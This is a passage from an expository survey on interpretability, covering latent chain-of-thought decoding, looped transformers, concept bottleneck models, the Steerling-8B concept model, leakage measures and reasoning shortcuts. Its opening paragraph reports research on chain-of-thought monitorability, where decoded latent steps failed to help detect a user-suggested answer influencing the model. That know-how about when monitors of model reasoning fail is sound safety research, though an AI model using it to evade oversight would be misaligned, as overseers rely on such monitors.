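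The decoder's text may also be uninformative in practice. In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) trained models to rely on an answer suggested by the user, then tried to detect when the suggestion had changed a model's answer. Giving a classifier the steps decoded from SIM-CoT did not improve detection. On arithmetic, the decoded steps often contained relevant numbers but were noisy and repetitive. On commonsense questions, the decoder turned every thought into the same empty pattern, beginning with "People". The detector that succeeded most consistently was a probe on the hidden representations of the answer, where no step loss applied.

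### Correct answers with unreadable states

Being able to read a network's intermediate states doesn't show that it uses them. Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, found that a network can follow the algorithm even when those states are unreadable. They trained two kinds of looped transformer only on final answers. MR-Loop adds the original input again at every pass, while DR-Loop receives it once. They tried to read the intermediate states by applying each network's own output layer to its hidden representations.

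In one task, the network starts at an entity in a graph and follows a list of relations from one entity to the next. After training on inputs of up to 12 tokens, MR-Loop could follow longer lists. Even on inputs of 15 tokens, its current entity could be read from the representation at the answer position with 100% accuracy. When Liang and colleagues replaced that representation with one from another example, the network applied the next relation in its own list to the other example's entity. This is good evidence that it was following the list step by step, although it had never received a state as a training target.

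Another task repeatedly multiplies a running value by a given number, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by 50. MR-Loop also gave correct answers on inputs longer than those in training, but most of the early running values were only weakly readable, and the values became clear mainly near the end. DR-Loop likewise solved some tasks while many of its intermediate states remained hard to read.

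Liang and colleagues suggest that the network doesn't always need the exact state. If the running value is 3 and the next multiplier is 10, the new value is 31. If the running value is 8, the calculation gives 81, which also becomes 31 after dividing by 50 and keeping the remainder. The network can therefore lose the difference between 3 and 8 without affecting the answer. Two different values never merge if 50 is replaced with a prime number such as 11 and the multipliers aren't zero. MR-Loop's states were much more readable when it learned the version with 11.

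This explanation is plausible, but the tests don't show that the networks merge such values. The output layer may also miss a state that the network stores in another form. Either way, the networks got the right answers on longer inputs without following the written procedure in a form the researchers could read.

The opposite also happened in DR-Loop, where an entity stayed readable but became much less useful for the next step. When first computed, the entity was easy to read and worked as the starting point for the next relation. After more passes, Liang and colleagues could still read it 96.9% of the time, but a score for how strongly it led to the correct next entity fell from 0.650 to 0.038. Adding a single direction to the hidden representation raised the score to 0.698. The representation had kept the entity's identity but lost something the next step needed, and a probe for the entity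 alone would have missed this loss.

Similar losses limit how far these networks extrapolate. MR-Loop answered 66% of the graph questions correctly with inputs of 20 tokens, but none of 64 questions with inputs of 30 tokens. On the longer inputs, its accuracy on a set of late steps was 5.5%, which rose to 83.6% when Liang and colleagues replaced the representation at the answer position with the one from a shorter version of the same question. The network could still perform the steps, but the representation it was working from had deteriorated. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (Liang and Pan, 2026) found a comparable pattern in CODI, which formed the correct intermediate states on short tasks but compressed or lost them on longer and harder ones.

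How much a readable state reveals about the computation depends partly on what training rewarded. MR-Loop's readable entities are informative partly because no loss rewarded them, and the swaps confirmed that the network used them. ORION, SIM-CoT and progress-aligned recurrence use losses that reward readable states, so a successful readout mainly confirms that training worked. There is stronger evidence that progress-aligned recurrence learned the procedure, because it kept working at sixteen times the training length.

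## Passing predictions through named concepts

A network trained with a loss on its hidden states can still compute its answer another way. A concept bottleneck model prevents this by computing the answer only from the values of named concepts, such as "striped chest". A person can then read these values, change one and see whether the answer changes.

### From input to concepts to label

By 2009, researchers were already recognising faces and animals through named attributes, but neural networks trained directly on the labels soon became more accurate. In 2020, Koh and colleagues showed how to convert an ordinary network into one that predicts through named concepts, by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept and adding a loss that ties each unit to its concept.

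Let g be the part of the network that predicts concepts from an input x, and f the part that predicts the label from the concepts. Each training example comes with its true concept values c and true label y. Koh and colleagues compare three ways to train the two parts, with each loss summed over the training examples.

| Training | Loss for g | Loss for f |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | concept loss(g(x), c) | label loss(f(c), y) |
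| Sequential | concept loss(g(x), c) | label loss(f(g(x)), y), with g already fixed |
| Joint | label loss(f(g(x)), y) + λ × concept loss(g(x), c) | the same sum |

In independent training, f learns from the true concepts but later has to use g's predictions. Sequential training lets f adapt to the mistakes g tends to make. In joint training, the label loss also changes g, so the predicted concepts can shift away from the true ones to get more labels right. A large λ prevents most of this shift.

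Suppose a model distinguishes Savannah sparrows from Le Conte's sparrows using three concepts and these invented weights:

score for Savannah = 3 × striped chest − 2 × warm-coloured chest − 2 × warm-coloured eyebrow

A logistic function turns the score into a probability, with a score of 0 giving 50%. For a photograph of a Savannah sparrow, g predicts 0.1 for the striped chest, 0.1 for the warm-coloured chest and 0.7 for the warm-coloured eyebrow. The score is 0.3 − 0.2 − 1.4 = −1.3, which makes the probability of Savannah 21%, so the model predicts Le Conte's. If a user sees the stripes and sets the first concept to 1, the score becomes 3 − 0.2 − 1.4 = 1.4, the probability rises to 80%, and the label changes to Savannah. This edit, called concept correction, requires the user to recognise a striped chest but not the species. It doesn't change the model's weights, so the model may miss the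 stripes again in the next photograph.

### X-rays and birds

Koh and colleagues tested the design on 36,369 knee x-ray examples and 11,788 bird photographs. The x-ray models graded arthritis from 0 to 3 using ten clinical variables, and the bird models chose among 200 species using 112 yes-or-no attributes. The original bird attributes were noisy, so Koh and colleagues gave each bird the attributes that most birds of its species had.

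The table shows errors on held-out examples. The x-ray figures are root mean square errors, which are averages that give extra weight to large mistakes. The standard network was not trained on concepts, so its concept errors come from linear probes fitted after training.

| Model | X-ray grade | X-ray concepts | Bird species | Bird attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
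| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 0.680 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

On x-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy, and the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the data to match the standard network. On birds, joint training came within 2.4 percentage points of the standard network's accuracy, while the other two bottleneck models were more than 6 points behind. The most accurate bird model, with an error rate of 16.2%, predicted the attributes as a side task and had no bottleneck, so correcting an attribute would not have changed its answer.

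Koh and colleagues offer a partial explanation for the x-ray result, based on linear regression. As the training data grows, the excess error of an independent bottleneck, divided by that of a standard model, is at most

(k/d × σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

Here k is the number of concepts, d is the number of input dimensions, and σ_Y² and σ_C² are the noise variances of the labels and the concepts. Excess error is the error beyond the unavoidable error from noise. With 10 concepts, 1,000 input dimensions and labels ten times as noisy as the concepts, the ratio is at most 0.1. If the concepts are as noisy as the labels, the bound rises to about 0.5. A bottleneck therefore helps most when there are few concepts and people can label them reliably.

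### What happens when someone corrects a concept

Koh and colleagues simulated an expert by replacing predicted concepts with the true values from the dataset. Correcting two concepts per x-ray reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model was slightly less accurate than the other two before any correction, but it was the most accurate once all ten concepts were corrected. This is because its second part was trained on true concept values, while the second part of each of the other models was trained on predicted ones.

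Correction can also increase the error. It did so slightly when Koh and colleagues trained a joint x-ray model with λ = 0.01 and replaced its concepts with the true ones, because the model's units no longer matched the concepts they were named after closely enough. Good concept predictions don't guarantee that correction will work well either. Replacing the small network that computes the grade with a single linear layer made corrections less effective, for reasons Koh and colleagues could not explain, even though the model's accuracy before correction was similar.

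Corrections also improved the bird models, but it took several to make a large difference. Each correction covered a randomly chosen group of related attributes, such as all the wing colours. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that the results are optimistic because the simulated expert never makes a mistake. The species-wide attributes also make the task easier, because a "true" attribute describes the typical member of the correct species, not necessarily the bird in the photograph.

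*Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) later proposed and compared several methods for intervening more effectively, and found qualitatively similar results for independent and joint models.

### Birds on new backgrounds

Koh and colleagues also tested whether the bottleneck discourages the shortcut of identifying a bird by its background. They cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted each species onto its own type of background, so every robin in the training set might appear against the sky. For the test, they shuffled the pairings, so the robins might all appear on grassland.

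The standard network misidentified 62.7% of the birds, compared with 48.2% for both the independent and joint bottlenecks and 49.6% for the sequential one. Many species share an attribute such as a black wing, so the attribute appears against many backgrounds in training. The background is therefore less useful for predicting the attribute than for predicting the species.

Even with this protection, the bottleneck models got about half the species wrong and made roughly twice as many attribute errors as the models trained and tested on the original photographs. Koh and colleagues stress that the benefit depends on the concepts and on what changes between training and use. They don't expect an arbitrary set of concepts to make a model more robust.

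A year later, *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn* (2021) found that the predicted concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input. A unit can therefore predict "striped chest" accurately without relying on the chest. The bird labels may encourage this. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* that a bird photographed from behind may still be labeled as having a striped chest, and a network can only get that label right by using other clues.

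### Lost accuracy, missing concepts and expensive labels

A single number per concept discards much of what an image shows, which can reduce accuracy. In 2022, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues replaced the number with a list of numbers, called a concept embedding. For each concept, the network computes one vector for "present" and one for "absent", then mixes them according to the predicted probability p:

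concept embedding = p × present vector + (1 − p) × absent vector

A user corrects the concept by setting p to 1 or 0. The vectors give the second part of the network more information, but some of it can be information that the concept's name doesn't cover, a problem known as leakage.

The list of concepts may also be incomplete. If two bird species look alike and differ only in their song, no list of visible attributes will be enough to distinguish them. Koh and colleagues suggest adding a side channel, a direct connection from the input to the label. This can restore accuracy but makes corrections less reliable. If the side channel also detects bone spurs, changing "bone spur" to "absent" in the bottleneck doesn't change the information the side channel passes to the label. A related approach adds unnamed concepts that the network learns itself and penalizes overlap with the named ones.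 Ismail and colleagues used it in 2024 for models that generate data.

The third problem is that someone has to annotate every concept in every training example, which is expensive. Researchers have increasingly used foundation models, large models trained on broad collections of data, for this annotation. In the label-free method that Oikarinen and colleagues published in 2023, a language model proposes the concepts, and a second model provides the training signal by scoring how well a text matches an image.

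Debole and colleagues tested the quality of concept labels from foundation models in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025). They found that the labels can differ considerably from those of experts, depending on the task, and that a model's concept accuracy is not strongly correlated with other measures of concept quality. Foundation models make it possible to build a bottleneck for almost any task, but the names on its units need checking against human judgement.

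### A language model with over a hundred thousand concepts

The first concept layers in language models used small sets of concepts for narrow tasks, such as sorting news into sport and business. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to Steerling-8B, a general language model with 8 billion parameters. They built the model at the company Guide Labs, so their tests of it are not independent.

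Steerling is a diffusion language model, which starts from blocks of masked tokens and fills them in, instead of writing strictly from left to right. A concept module sits between the transformer and the output layer. It splits each hidden representation h into three parts:

h = named part + unnamed part + remainder

The named part is a weighted sum of 33,732 vectors, one for each labelled concept. The weights show how strongly each concept is active. The unnamed part combines another 101,196 vectors whose meanings the model learns without labels. In the final version, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts are active at a time.

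The output layer is linear, so a token's score is the sum of the contributions from named concepts, unnamed concepts and the remainder. Suppose these contribute 4, 1.5 and 0.5 points to the score for "goalkeeper", for a total of 6. If a football concept supplies 3 of the 4 points from named concepts, removing its contribution from the sum lowers the score to 3.

This arithmetic is exact, but it explains only the last step. The transformer still computes the concept activations in the usual opaque way, and Madsen and colleagues do not claim to have made the whole model understandable. The module is also much less strict than the original bottleneck, because the remainder holds whatever the two concept parts miss. The three parts therefore always add up to the original hidden representation, and no information has to be lost.

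Training randomly drops the remainder to discourage the model from relying on it. In the final chat version, named and unnamed concepts together account for 89% of the size of the contributions to token scores, but this figure overstates how much a person could interpret because it includes the unnamed concepts. Madsen and colleagues tried removing the remainder from a smaller model, but kept it because accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible endings to short passages, fell from about 36% to 31%.

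### Where Steerling's labels come from

Models rather than people labelled Steerling's training text. A language model, Mistral Small, wrote about 500 million descriptive tags for passages from 6.6 million documents. Madsen and colleagues grouped similar tags, removed incoherent groups and had Mistral Small name the rest, which left the 33,732 concepts. A smaller model then assigned these concepts to about 11 billion passages.

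Mistral Small also rated how well the assigned concepts matched the text, from 1 for absent to 5 for central. The concepts derived from the original tags averaged 3.50. Those the smaller model assigned to new passages averaged 2.94, close to "moderately present". People also rated some of the samples, and their scores were about 0.4 points higher than Mistral Small's.

Madsen and colleagues separately tested whether people recognise the concepts. Nine annotators saw the most characteristic words for each of 100 concepts, but not the concept's name. In 55% of responses they judged that the words formed a recognisable concept, and in 17% that the words were incoherent. For 34 of the concepts, annotators then rated several possible names without knowing where the names came from. The machine-written names averaged 3.98 out of 5, names written by other annotators 3.50, and names borrowed from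 similar concepts 2.72 or less. This is fairly good evidence that the names suit the words from the labelled passages. The study didn't test whether Steerling's own concept activations correspond to those names.

The labels say which concepts occur in a passage, but not where. The concept loss therefore combines the activations across the passage's masked tokens:

probability that the concept occurs = 1 − Π (1 − activation at each token)

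If a concept's activations at three tokens are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the result is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3, or about 0.78. The model can satisfy the loss by activating the concept strongly at just one token.

Early in training, the output layer receives the labelled concepts instead of the predicted ones, much as in Koh and colleagues' independent training. Steerling then gradually switches to its own predictions. The timing of this switch affects whether the concepts keep their meanings. In an experiment with a smaller model, Madsen and colleagues compared switching completely during the first phase of training with continuing to supply the labelled concepts half the time. Benchmark performance was the same, but when Mistral Small rated how well the words each concept promoted matched its name, the complete switch scored about 2.6 out of 5 and the partial switch about 3.7.

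### What the concepts cost

Before chat training, Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks. Six open models of similar size scored between 48.2% and 67.3%, with a mean of 57.8%. On this basis, Madsen and colleagues state that Steerling comes within about 10% of its peers. The gap was much wider after chat training, when Steerling averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks and five comparable models had a mean of 45.4%. Three of those five scored above 50%.

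These gaps don't isolate the effect of the concepts, because the other models used 2 to 16 times as much computation and different training data. Madsen and colleagues ran a better-controlled comparison, training small models with and without the concept module on the same data. They conclude that the module worsens performance by a small, fixed amount regardless of scale. The evidence for this at Steerling's size is indirect. Steerling used about 250 times as much computation as the largest training run in the comparison, and they did not train a matching 8-billion-parameter model without concepts. Their formula for models with concepts predicted Steerling's loss fairly well (2.61 against an actual 2.72), but that doesn't show how well the matching model would have done.

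### Testing control over Steerling

Madsen and colleagues steer the model towards a concept by adding the concept's vector to the hidden representations at several layers of the transformer. They tested this on 72 randomly chosen concepts, generating 128 tokens from a fixed prompt for each. Mistral Small gave each text two scores from 0 to 2, one for how clearly it expressed the concept and one for how well it read. They combined the two scores using the harmonic mean, which is low if either score is low.

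| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| First training phase, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| First training phase, concept described in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| First training phase, steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Second training phase, steering | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Steering expressed the concept more strongly than prompting did, but it produced worse text and scored lower overall. About a third of the concepts never became active in the module, however strongly Madsen and colleagues added their vectors. The model had learned to use these vectors in its output layer, but it had never been trained with them added to its earlier layers.

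The second phase therefore included short periods of training on steering. After adding a concept's vector, Madsen and colleagues rewarded the model for activating that concept and for giving more probability to words associated with it. In a shorter trial run, this raised the harmonic mean from 1.088 to 1.189 with little change in benchmark scores. In the full model, steering scored 1.148, slightly below the score for prompting the earlier version.

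The results show that people can influence Steerling through its named concepts, but are weaker evidence that the names are accurate. The same language model tagged the text, named the concepts and judged the steered outputs, so the way it interprets a concept may have shaped all three. Unlike concept correction, steering changes the layers that feed the concept module, so its success depends on how the transformer responds as well as on the exact sum at the end.

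### Do named concepts help people decide?

Bogani and colleagues tested the practical value of concept bottlenecks in two studies. In one, 363 participants classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, and in the other, 342 classified photographs of Savannah and Le Conte's sparrows. Each model used six concepts, such as "time pressure" for emails and "striped chest" for birds. The researchers trained the two parts of each model independently.

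Participants were randomly assigned to one of four groups. The first group worked without help, the second saw the model's label, the third saw the label and the concepts, and the fourth could also change the concepts and see the label update. Everyone classified ten items without learning whether their answers were right. The model was right on eight of the ten, so following it every time would have given 80% accuracy.

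| Help from the model | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and concepts that users can change | 83% | 83% |

For emails, all three kinds of help improved accuracy, with no significant differences between them. Concepts did help people resist the model's mistakes, since people who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time when the model was wrong, compared with 55% for those who saw only the label. For sparrows, both concept groups did significantly better than people without help, while the label-only group did not. But neither concept group did significantly better than the label-only group, so the main comparison doesn't establish that the concepts themselves made people more accurate.

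Participants mostly used correction as its designers intended. In the sparrow study, they changed 33% of the wrongly detected concepts but only 5% of the correct ones. They classified 88% of the birds correctly when they changed at least one concept, and 79% when they changed none. For emails, they changed 22% of the wrong concepts and 9% of the correct ones, but accuracy was about the same with or without a change. Judging whether an email creates "time pressure" is more subjective than judging whether a bird has stripes.

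About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. When Bogani and colleagues excluded them from the sparrow study, the group's accuracy rose to 86%, significantly above the label-only group (p = 0.049). This is the only evidence that a concept bottleneck improved overall accuracy beyond a plain label, and it is weak. The exclusion removed people from only one group, and those who remained may have been more motivated. Bogani and colleagues reply that the same exclusion brought no comparable gain for emails, so motivation is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

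People were more confident about sparrows with the interactive model than with no help. But in both studies, people who changed concepts rated the model's ability to outperform a novice lower than the label-only group did. Seeing the model's mistakes may have reduced their trust in it.

These studies are much larger than earlier ones, which had as few as 13 people per group, but they tested the concepts under favourable conditions. Bogani and colleagues chose six concepts per task to keep the display manageable, and for sparrows they used only photographs in which every concept was clearly visible. Steerling, by contrast, can activate up to 32 named concepts for a single token.

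## When concepts carry more than their names say

A concept bottleneck usually passes on a probability for each concept rather than a yes or no. For a furry animal, the first part of the network might give "fur" a value of 0.95 or 0.83. Both mean that fur is probably present, but the second part receives the exact number, and the difference can carry information about something other than fur. This is called leakage, and it weakens the design's main advantage, which is that a person can understand a prediction by reading the concepts.

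### A code in the decimals

Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, give the example of an animal classifier with the concepts "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs have both, so the true concepts don't distinguish them. But the network can give "fur" a slightly higher probability than "tail" for cats, and the reverse for dogs. The second part of the network can then separate cats from dogs just by comparing the two probabilities.

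Joint training favours this code because it lowers the label loss by more than it raises the concept loss. Suppose a network gives both "tail" and "fur" a probability of 0.95 for every cat and dog, and has to guess the animal. Its concept loss is 0.10 per image and its label loss is 0.69. Now suppose it lowers "tail" to 0.83 for cats and "fur" to 0.83 for dogs. The concept loss rises to 0.24, but if the second part can now give the right animal a probability of 0.99, the label loss falls to 0.01. With λ = 1, the total drops from 0.80 to 0.25.

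The code lowers the total loss for any λ below about 5. A larger λ may only make the code subtler. Lowering the probability from 0.95 to 0.94 adds 0.01 to the concept loss, so if the second part can still detect the difference, this subtler code lowers the total loss for any λ up to about 65. Ordinary concept accuracy won't reveal the code, because 0.95, 0.94 and 0.83 all count as "yes".

### Telling odd from even without useful concepts

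Leakage can occur even when the two parts are trained one after the other and the first part never learns from the labels. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed this with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. The task was to say whether a digit is odd or even, and the only concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed all 4s and 5s from the training and test images, so the true value of both concepts was always "no". They trained the concept predictor, froze it, and then trained a second network to predict odd or even from the predictor's two probabilities. The second network reached 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

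This happens because a concept's probability depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "yes" and "no". If 9s tend to get a score of −3 for "is a 4" and 0s a score of −5, the logistic function turns these into probabilities of 0.047 and 0.007. Both mean "not a 4", but the difference between them can be used to tell the odd digit from the even one. In the experiment, the "is a 4" output roughly followed the direction along which the images vary most, with a correlation of −0.72. Position along that direction alone predicts whether a digit is odd or even with 86% accuracy.

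*Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) repeated the test, though it describes the missing digits as 3s and 4s. Rounding each probability to yes or no lowered accuracy from 67% to 50.5%, so in this case rounding removed all the useful information.

With enough concepts, even yes-or-no values can describe an image in detail. Mahinpei and colleagues created meaningless concepts by randomly dividing the space of possible images in two and labelling one side "yes". They again predicted whether a digit was odd or even, using images of 0, 1, 6 and 7. Increasing the number of concepts from one to 100 raised accuracy from 56% to 78% with yes-or-no values and from 59% to 92% with probabilities, compared with 99% from the pixels. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the named concepts are relevant to the task.

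### How to measure leakage

Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, define leakage as the accuracy a model gains beyond what the true concepts allow:

leakage = max(model's accuracy − best possible accuracy from the true concepts, 0)

In the digit test, this is 69 − 50 = 19 percentage points. Another of Mahinpei and colleagues' experiments shows how to calculate the limit. It uses three independent yes-or-no facts, each true half the time, and the label is "yes" if at least two are true. The bottleneck contains only two of the facts. Half the time these two agree, which determines the label. Otherwise the label depends on the third fact, and a guess is right half the time. The true concepts therefore allow at most 75% accuracy. A jointly trained bottleneck scored above 90%, so it leaked more than 15 points.

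The definition makes an exception for models with a side channel. Such a model is supposed to use information that the concepts lack, so it can exceed the limit without leakage.

The measure can also fail to detect leakage. If the true concepts completely determine the label, the limit is 100% and measured leakage is always zero, whatever information the concept values carry. This is the case for the standard bird photographs, where every bird of a species has the same attributes. The measure also misses leakage that only compensates for wrongly predicted concepts.

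Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, measure information instead of accuracy:

leakage = H(label | true concepts) − H(label | true and predicted concepts)

H is the remaining uncertainty about the label, in bits if the logarithms have base 2. In the example with three facts, the two true concepts leave no uncertainty half the time and one bit the other half, so H averages 0.5 bits. If the predicted concepts also reveal the third fact, they leak 0.5 bits. This measure can detect a leak too small to change the model's answer, but it is also zero when the true concepts determine the label.

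Makonnen and colleagues estimate leakage by training one classifier on the true concepts and another on both the true and predicted concepts, then comparing their losses. On synthetic data with known amounts of leakage, the estimates generally followed the true trend. However, they also depended on the type of classifier and were sometimes negative, which leakage cannot be.

A third measure covers information that may be irrelevant to the label. In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) choose a factor outside the concept list, such as the colour of a wall in the picture. They measure what share of the uncertainty about that factor disappears when a classifier is given the bottleneck's values as well as the true concepts. This works even if the true concepts determine the label, but someone has to annotate the extra factors.

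### Why correcting a concept can make the answer worse

Take a cat for which the leaky network gives "fur" 0.95 and "tail" 0.83. The second part has learned that a higher value for "fur" than for "tail" means a cat, so it answers correctly. If a user sees the tail and sets "tail" to 1, it becomes the higher value and the answer changes to "dog". If the user also sets "fur" to 1, the two values are equal and the model's answer is no better than a guess. Both corrections are accurate, but together they erase the difference in values that the model relied on.

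Kalampalikis and colleagues observed this with pictures of clothing. One of their concepts was "Tops", which covers T-shirts, pullovers and shirts. Using only the true concept values, a model could classify the ten kinds of item with at most 60% accuracy. An ordinary bottleneck reached 91%, but its accuracy fell to 60% as they replaced more of its predicted concepts with true values.

This can happen even when no concepts are missing. Havasi and colleagues used bird photographs and hospital records for which the true concepts fully determine the label. Models trained jointly or sequentially still made mistakes after every concept had been corrected because, as in Koh and colleagues' x-ray models, the second part had learned from predicted concepts rather than true ones.

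### Making each unit represent only its concept

Almudévar and colleagues argue that the training objective does not impose a bottleneck. The concept loss requires each unit to contain enough information to predict its concept, but nothing requires the unit to exclude other information. A unit could even encode the whole image and still satisfy the loss, as long as the concept could be read from the unit.

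Their remedy, the minimal concept bottleneck model, adds a loss in the opposite direction, which makes the unit's value predictable from the true concept. For a yes-or-no concept, the target is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. Apart from constant factors, the added loss is

γ × Σ (unit's value − target)²

where γ sets its strength. Suppose the "striped chest" unit has a value of 4.1 for one striped bird and 2.2 for another. The ordinary concept loss is low for both, since they correspond to probabilities of 98% and 90%. The added loss penalises them by 1.21 and 0.64 and pulls both towards 3, where nothing distinguishes the two birds. Random noise added to each unit blurs the small differences that remain.

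The table compares an ordinary bottleneck with the strictest version of the remedy. Leakage is the average share of uncertainty removed about factors that matter to the task but that the concepts omit.

| Images | Leakage, ordinary | Leakage, minimal | Task accuracy, ordinary | Task accuracy, minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple objects (MPI3D) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Simple objects (Shapes3D) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
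| Everyday photographs (CIFAR-10) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Birds | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| Animals (AwA2) | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

On the simple objects, the task is to name the object's shape, which is not one of the concepts. A working bottleneck should therefore produce the large fall in accuracy, which shows that the ordinary model's near-perfect score came mostly from leakage. The ordinary bottleneck also kept 21% of the information about orientation in Shapes3D, although orientation is useless for the task. The remedy removed all of that information at every strength. So some leakage is left over from the image and doesn't come from training the model to predict the label.

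The evidence is much weaker for photographs. On CIFAR-10 the remedy barely reduced leakage, and on birds it reduced leakage by 1.4 percentage points, only slightly more than the variation between runs. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing all the extra information remains difficult for highly varied images. Low measured leakage can also be misleading. With a weaker penalty on Shapes3D, leakage was only 2.5% while accuracy stayed at 100%. The measure covered only floor and wall colour, so information about shape was presumably still leaking.

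The remedy made corrections more useful. Ordinary bottlenecks sometimes made more errors as Almudévar and colleagues corrected more concepts. The minimal models with weak or medium penalties benefited most from correction, especially when some concepts remained uncorrected. On the animal photographs, where every model leaked little, all of them responded to correction almost equally well, which supports the view that leakage made corrections fail elsewhere.

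### What other remedies cost

Independent training prevents the second part from learning a code, because that part trains only on the true concept values, which are always 0 or 1. With hard concepts, the model also passes on only a yes or no for each concept when it is in use. Havasi and colleagues compared both methods with joint training on bird photographs. They measured concept accuracy as the share of photographs with all 112 concepts right.

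| Model | All concepts right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, probabilities | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Joint, λ = 1 | 47.7% | 75.4% |
| Joint, λ = 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Joint, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard concepts | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard concepts, predicted one after another | 81.4% | 81.7% |

Independent training was about 10 percentage points less accurate than the best joint model. The joint model with λ = 0.01 almost never predicted every concept correctly, but it identified the species correctly 82% of the time. This suggests leakage but doesn't prove it, because a single wrong attribute out of 112 counts as a failure on the concept score and may not affect the species prediction. The failed corrections are stronger evidence of leakage.

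Hard concepts can lose accuracy because the network predicts each one separately. If a wing is equally likely to be brown or grey, separate yes-or-no draws give both colours a quarter of the time and neither colour a quarter of the time. Havasi and colleagues therefore predict the concepts in sequence, so each prediction depends on the earlier ones. This brought accuracy within one point of the best joint model, and corrections improved it further, but training took roughly five to seven times as long.

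The comparison may make hard concepts look better than they are. On birds, the hard models had a larger second part and trained for 150 to 200 passes over the data, compared with 60 for the others. Leakage can't explain the gap between the independent model's score of 48% and the plain hard model's 68%, because both train their concept predictors on the same objective.

Rounding also discards genuine uncertainty about a concept, which can be informative. Lockhart and colleagues keep some of it by running the concept predictor many times with random units switched off and averaging the rounded results. In a synthetic test where one class consisted of cases with an ambiguous concept, this raised accuracy from 52% with plain rounding to 95%. On the digits, accuracy stayed at 50%, so the method didn't bring the leakage back. Averaging the results without rounding them first did bring it back,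 giving 65% accuracy.

Kalampalikis and colleagues instead restrict which concepts can affect which labels. In their clothing model, the score for "T-shirt" can draw on "Tops" but not on the concept for shoes. The model scored 57%, just under the 60% limit, with no measured leakage. When they removed these restrictions but kept the specified links among the concepts, leakage returned. It was 30 points, or 8 points if the model also had to treat some concepts as mutually exclusive. The method depends on a designer knowing which connections make sense. "Tops" could also still carry extra information, although labels not connected to it couldn't use that information.

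Unlike these remedies, a side channel can supply information that the concept list lacks. Adding one to the restricted clothing model raised its accuracy to 92%. To keep the model from ignoring the concepts, Kalampalikis and colleagues switch off the whole side channel at random during training. Koh and colleagues had warned that side channels could make corrections less effective. Havasi and colleagues found little sign of this when they combined hard concepts with a side channel of unnamed yes-or-no concepts. With very few named concepts, corrections to the bird model were less effective at first but soon caught up.

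### Concepts with the wrong meaning

The networks described so far were trained on labelled concepts. In neuro-symbolic learning, people often supply the rule that connects the concepts to the final label but don't label the concepts themselves. Designers hope the rule will force the network to learn the right concepts.

A simple rule shows why this can fail. Each input contains two images, each showing a 0 or a 1, and the label is the exclusive-or of the two bits, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. A network that classifies every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 still gets every label right. It classifies (0, 1) as (1, 0), which still differ, and (0, 0) as (1, 1), which still match. More data can't help, because the flipped classification gives the correct label for every possible pair.

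*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) describes reasoning shortcuts, in which a network fits the training labels as well as possible but with the wrong concepts. In the paper's example, a self-driving car must stop for pedestrians and for red lights. If it classifies pedestrians as red lights, it still stops every time it should. But if engineers reuse the same concepts in an ambulance that may ignore red lights in an emergency, the ambulance could drive into people. Unlike leakage, which adds information to a concept that may otherwise be correct, a reasoning shortcut makes the concept itself wrong, so rounding its value to yes or no doesn't fix it.

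*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces the problem to symmetries in the rules. In one example, a network learns digits from sums, and swapping the digits 1 and 2 still satisfies every sum it was given.

### When a shortcut can be ruled out

Marconato and colleagues count the possible solutions. Let α be a way of reading the concepts, which turns each true combination g into a predicted one. A reading fits the training data if

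rule(α(g)) = rule(g) for every combination g in the data

The correct reading always fits the labels, and every other reading that fits them is a shortcut. For exclusive-or, the network can read each of the four pairs of bits as either of the two pairs with the same label, which gives 2⁴ = 16 readings. Extra requirements reduce that number.

| Training requirement | Readings that fit |
|---|---|
| Correct exclusive-or only | 16 |
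| Also label both bits whenever the pair is (0, 0) | 8 |
| Also predict whether both bits are 1 | 4 |
| Also read different pairs differently | 4 |
| Also read each bit separately, with the same network | 2 |
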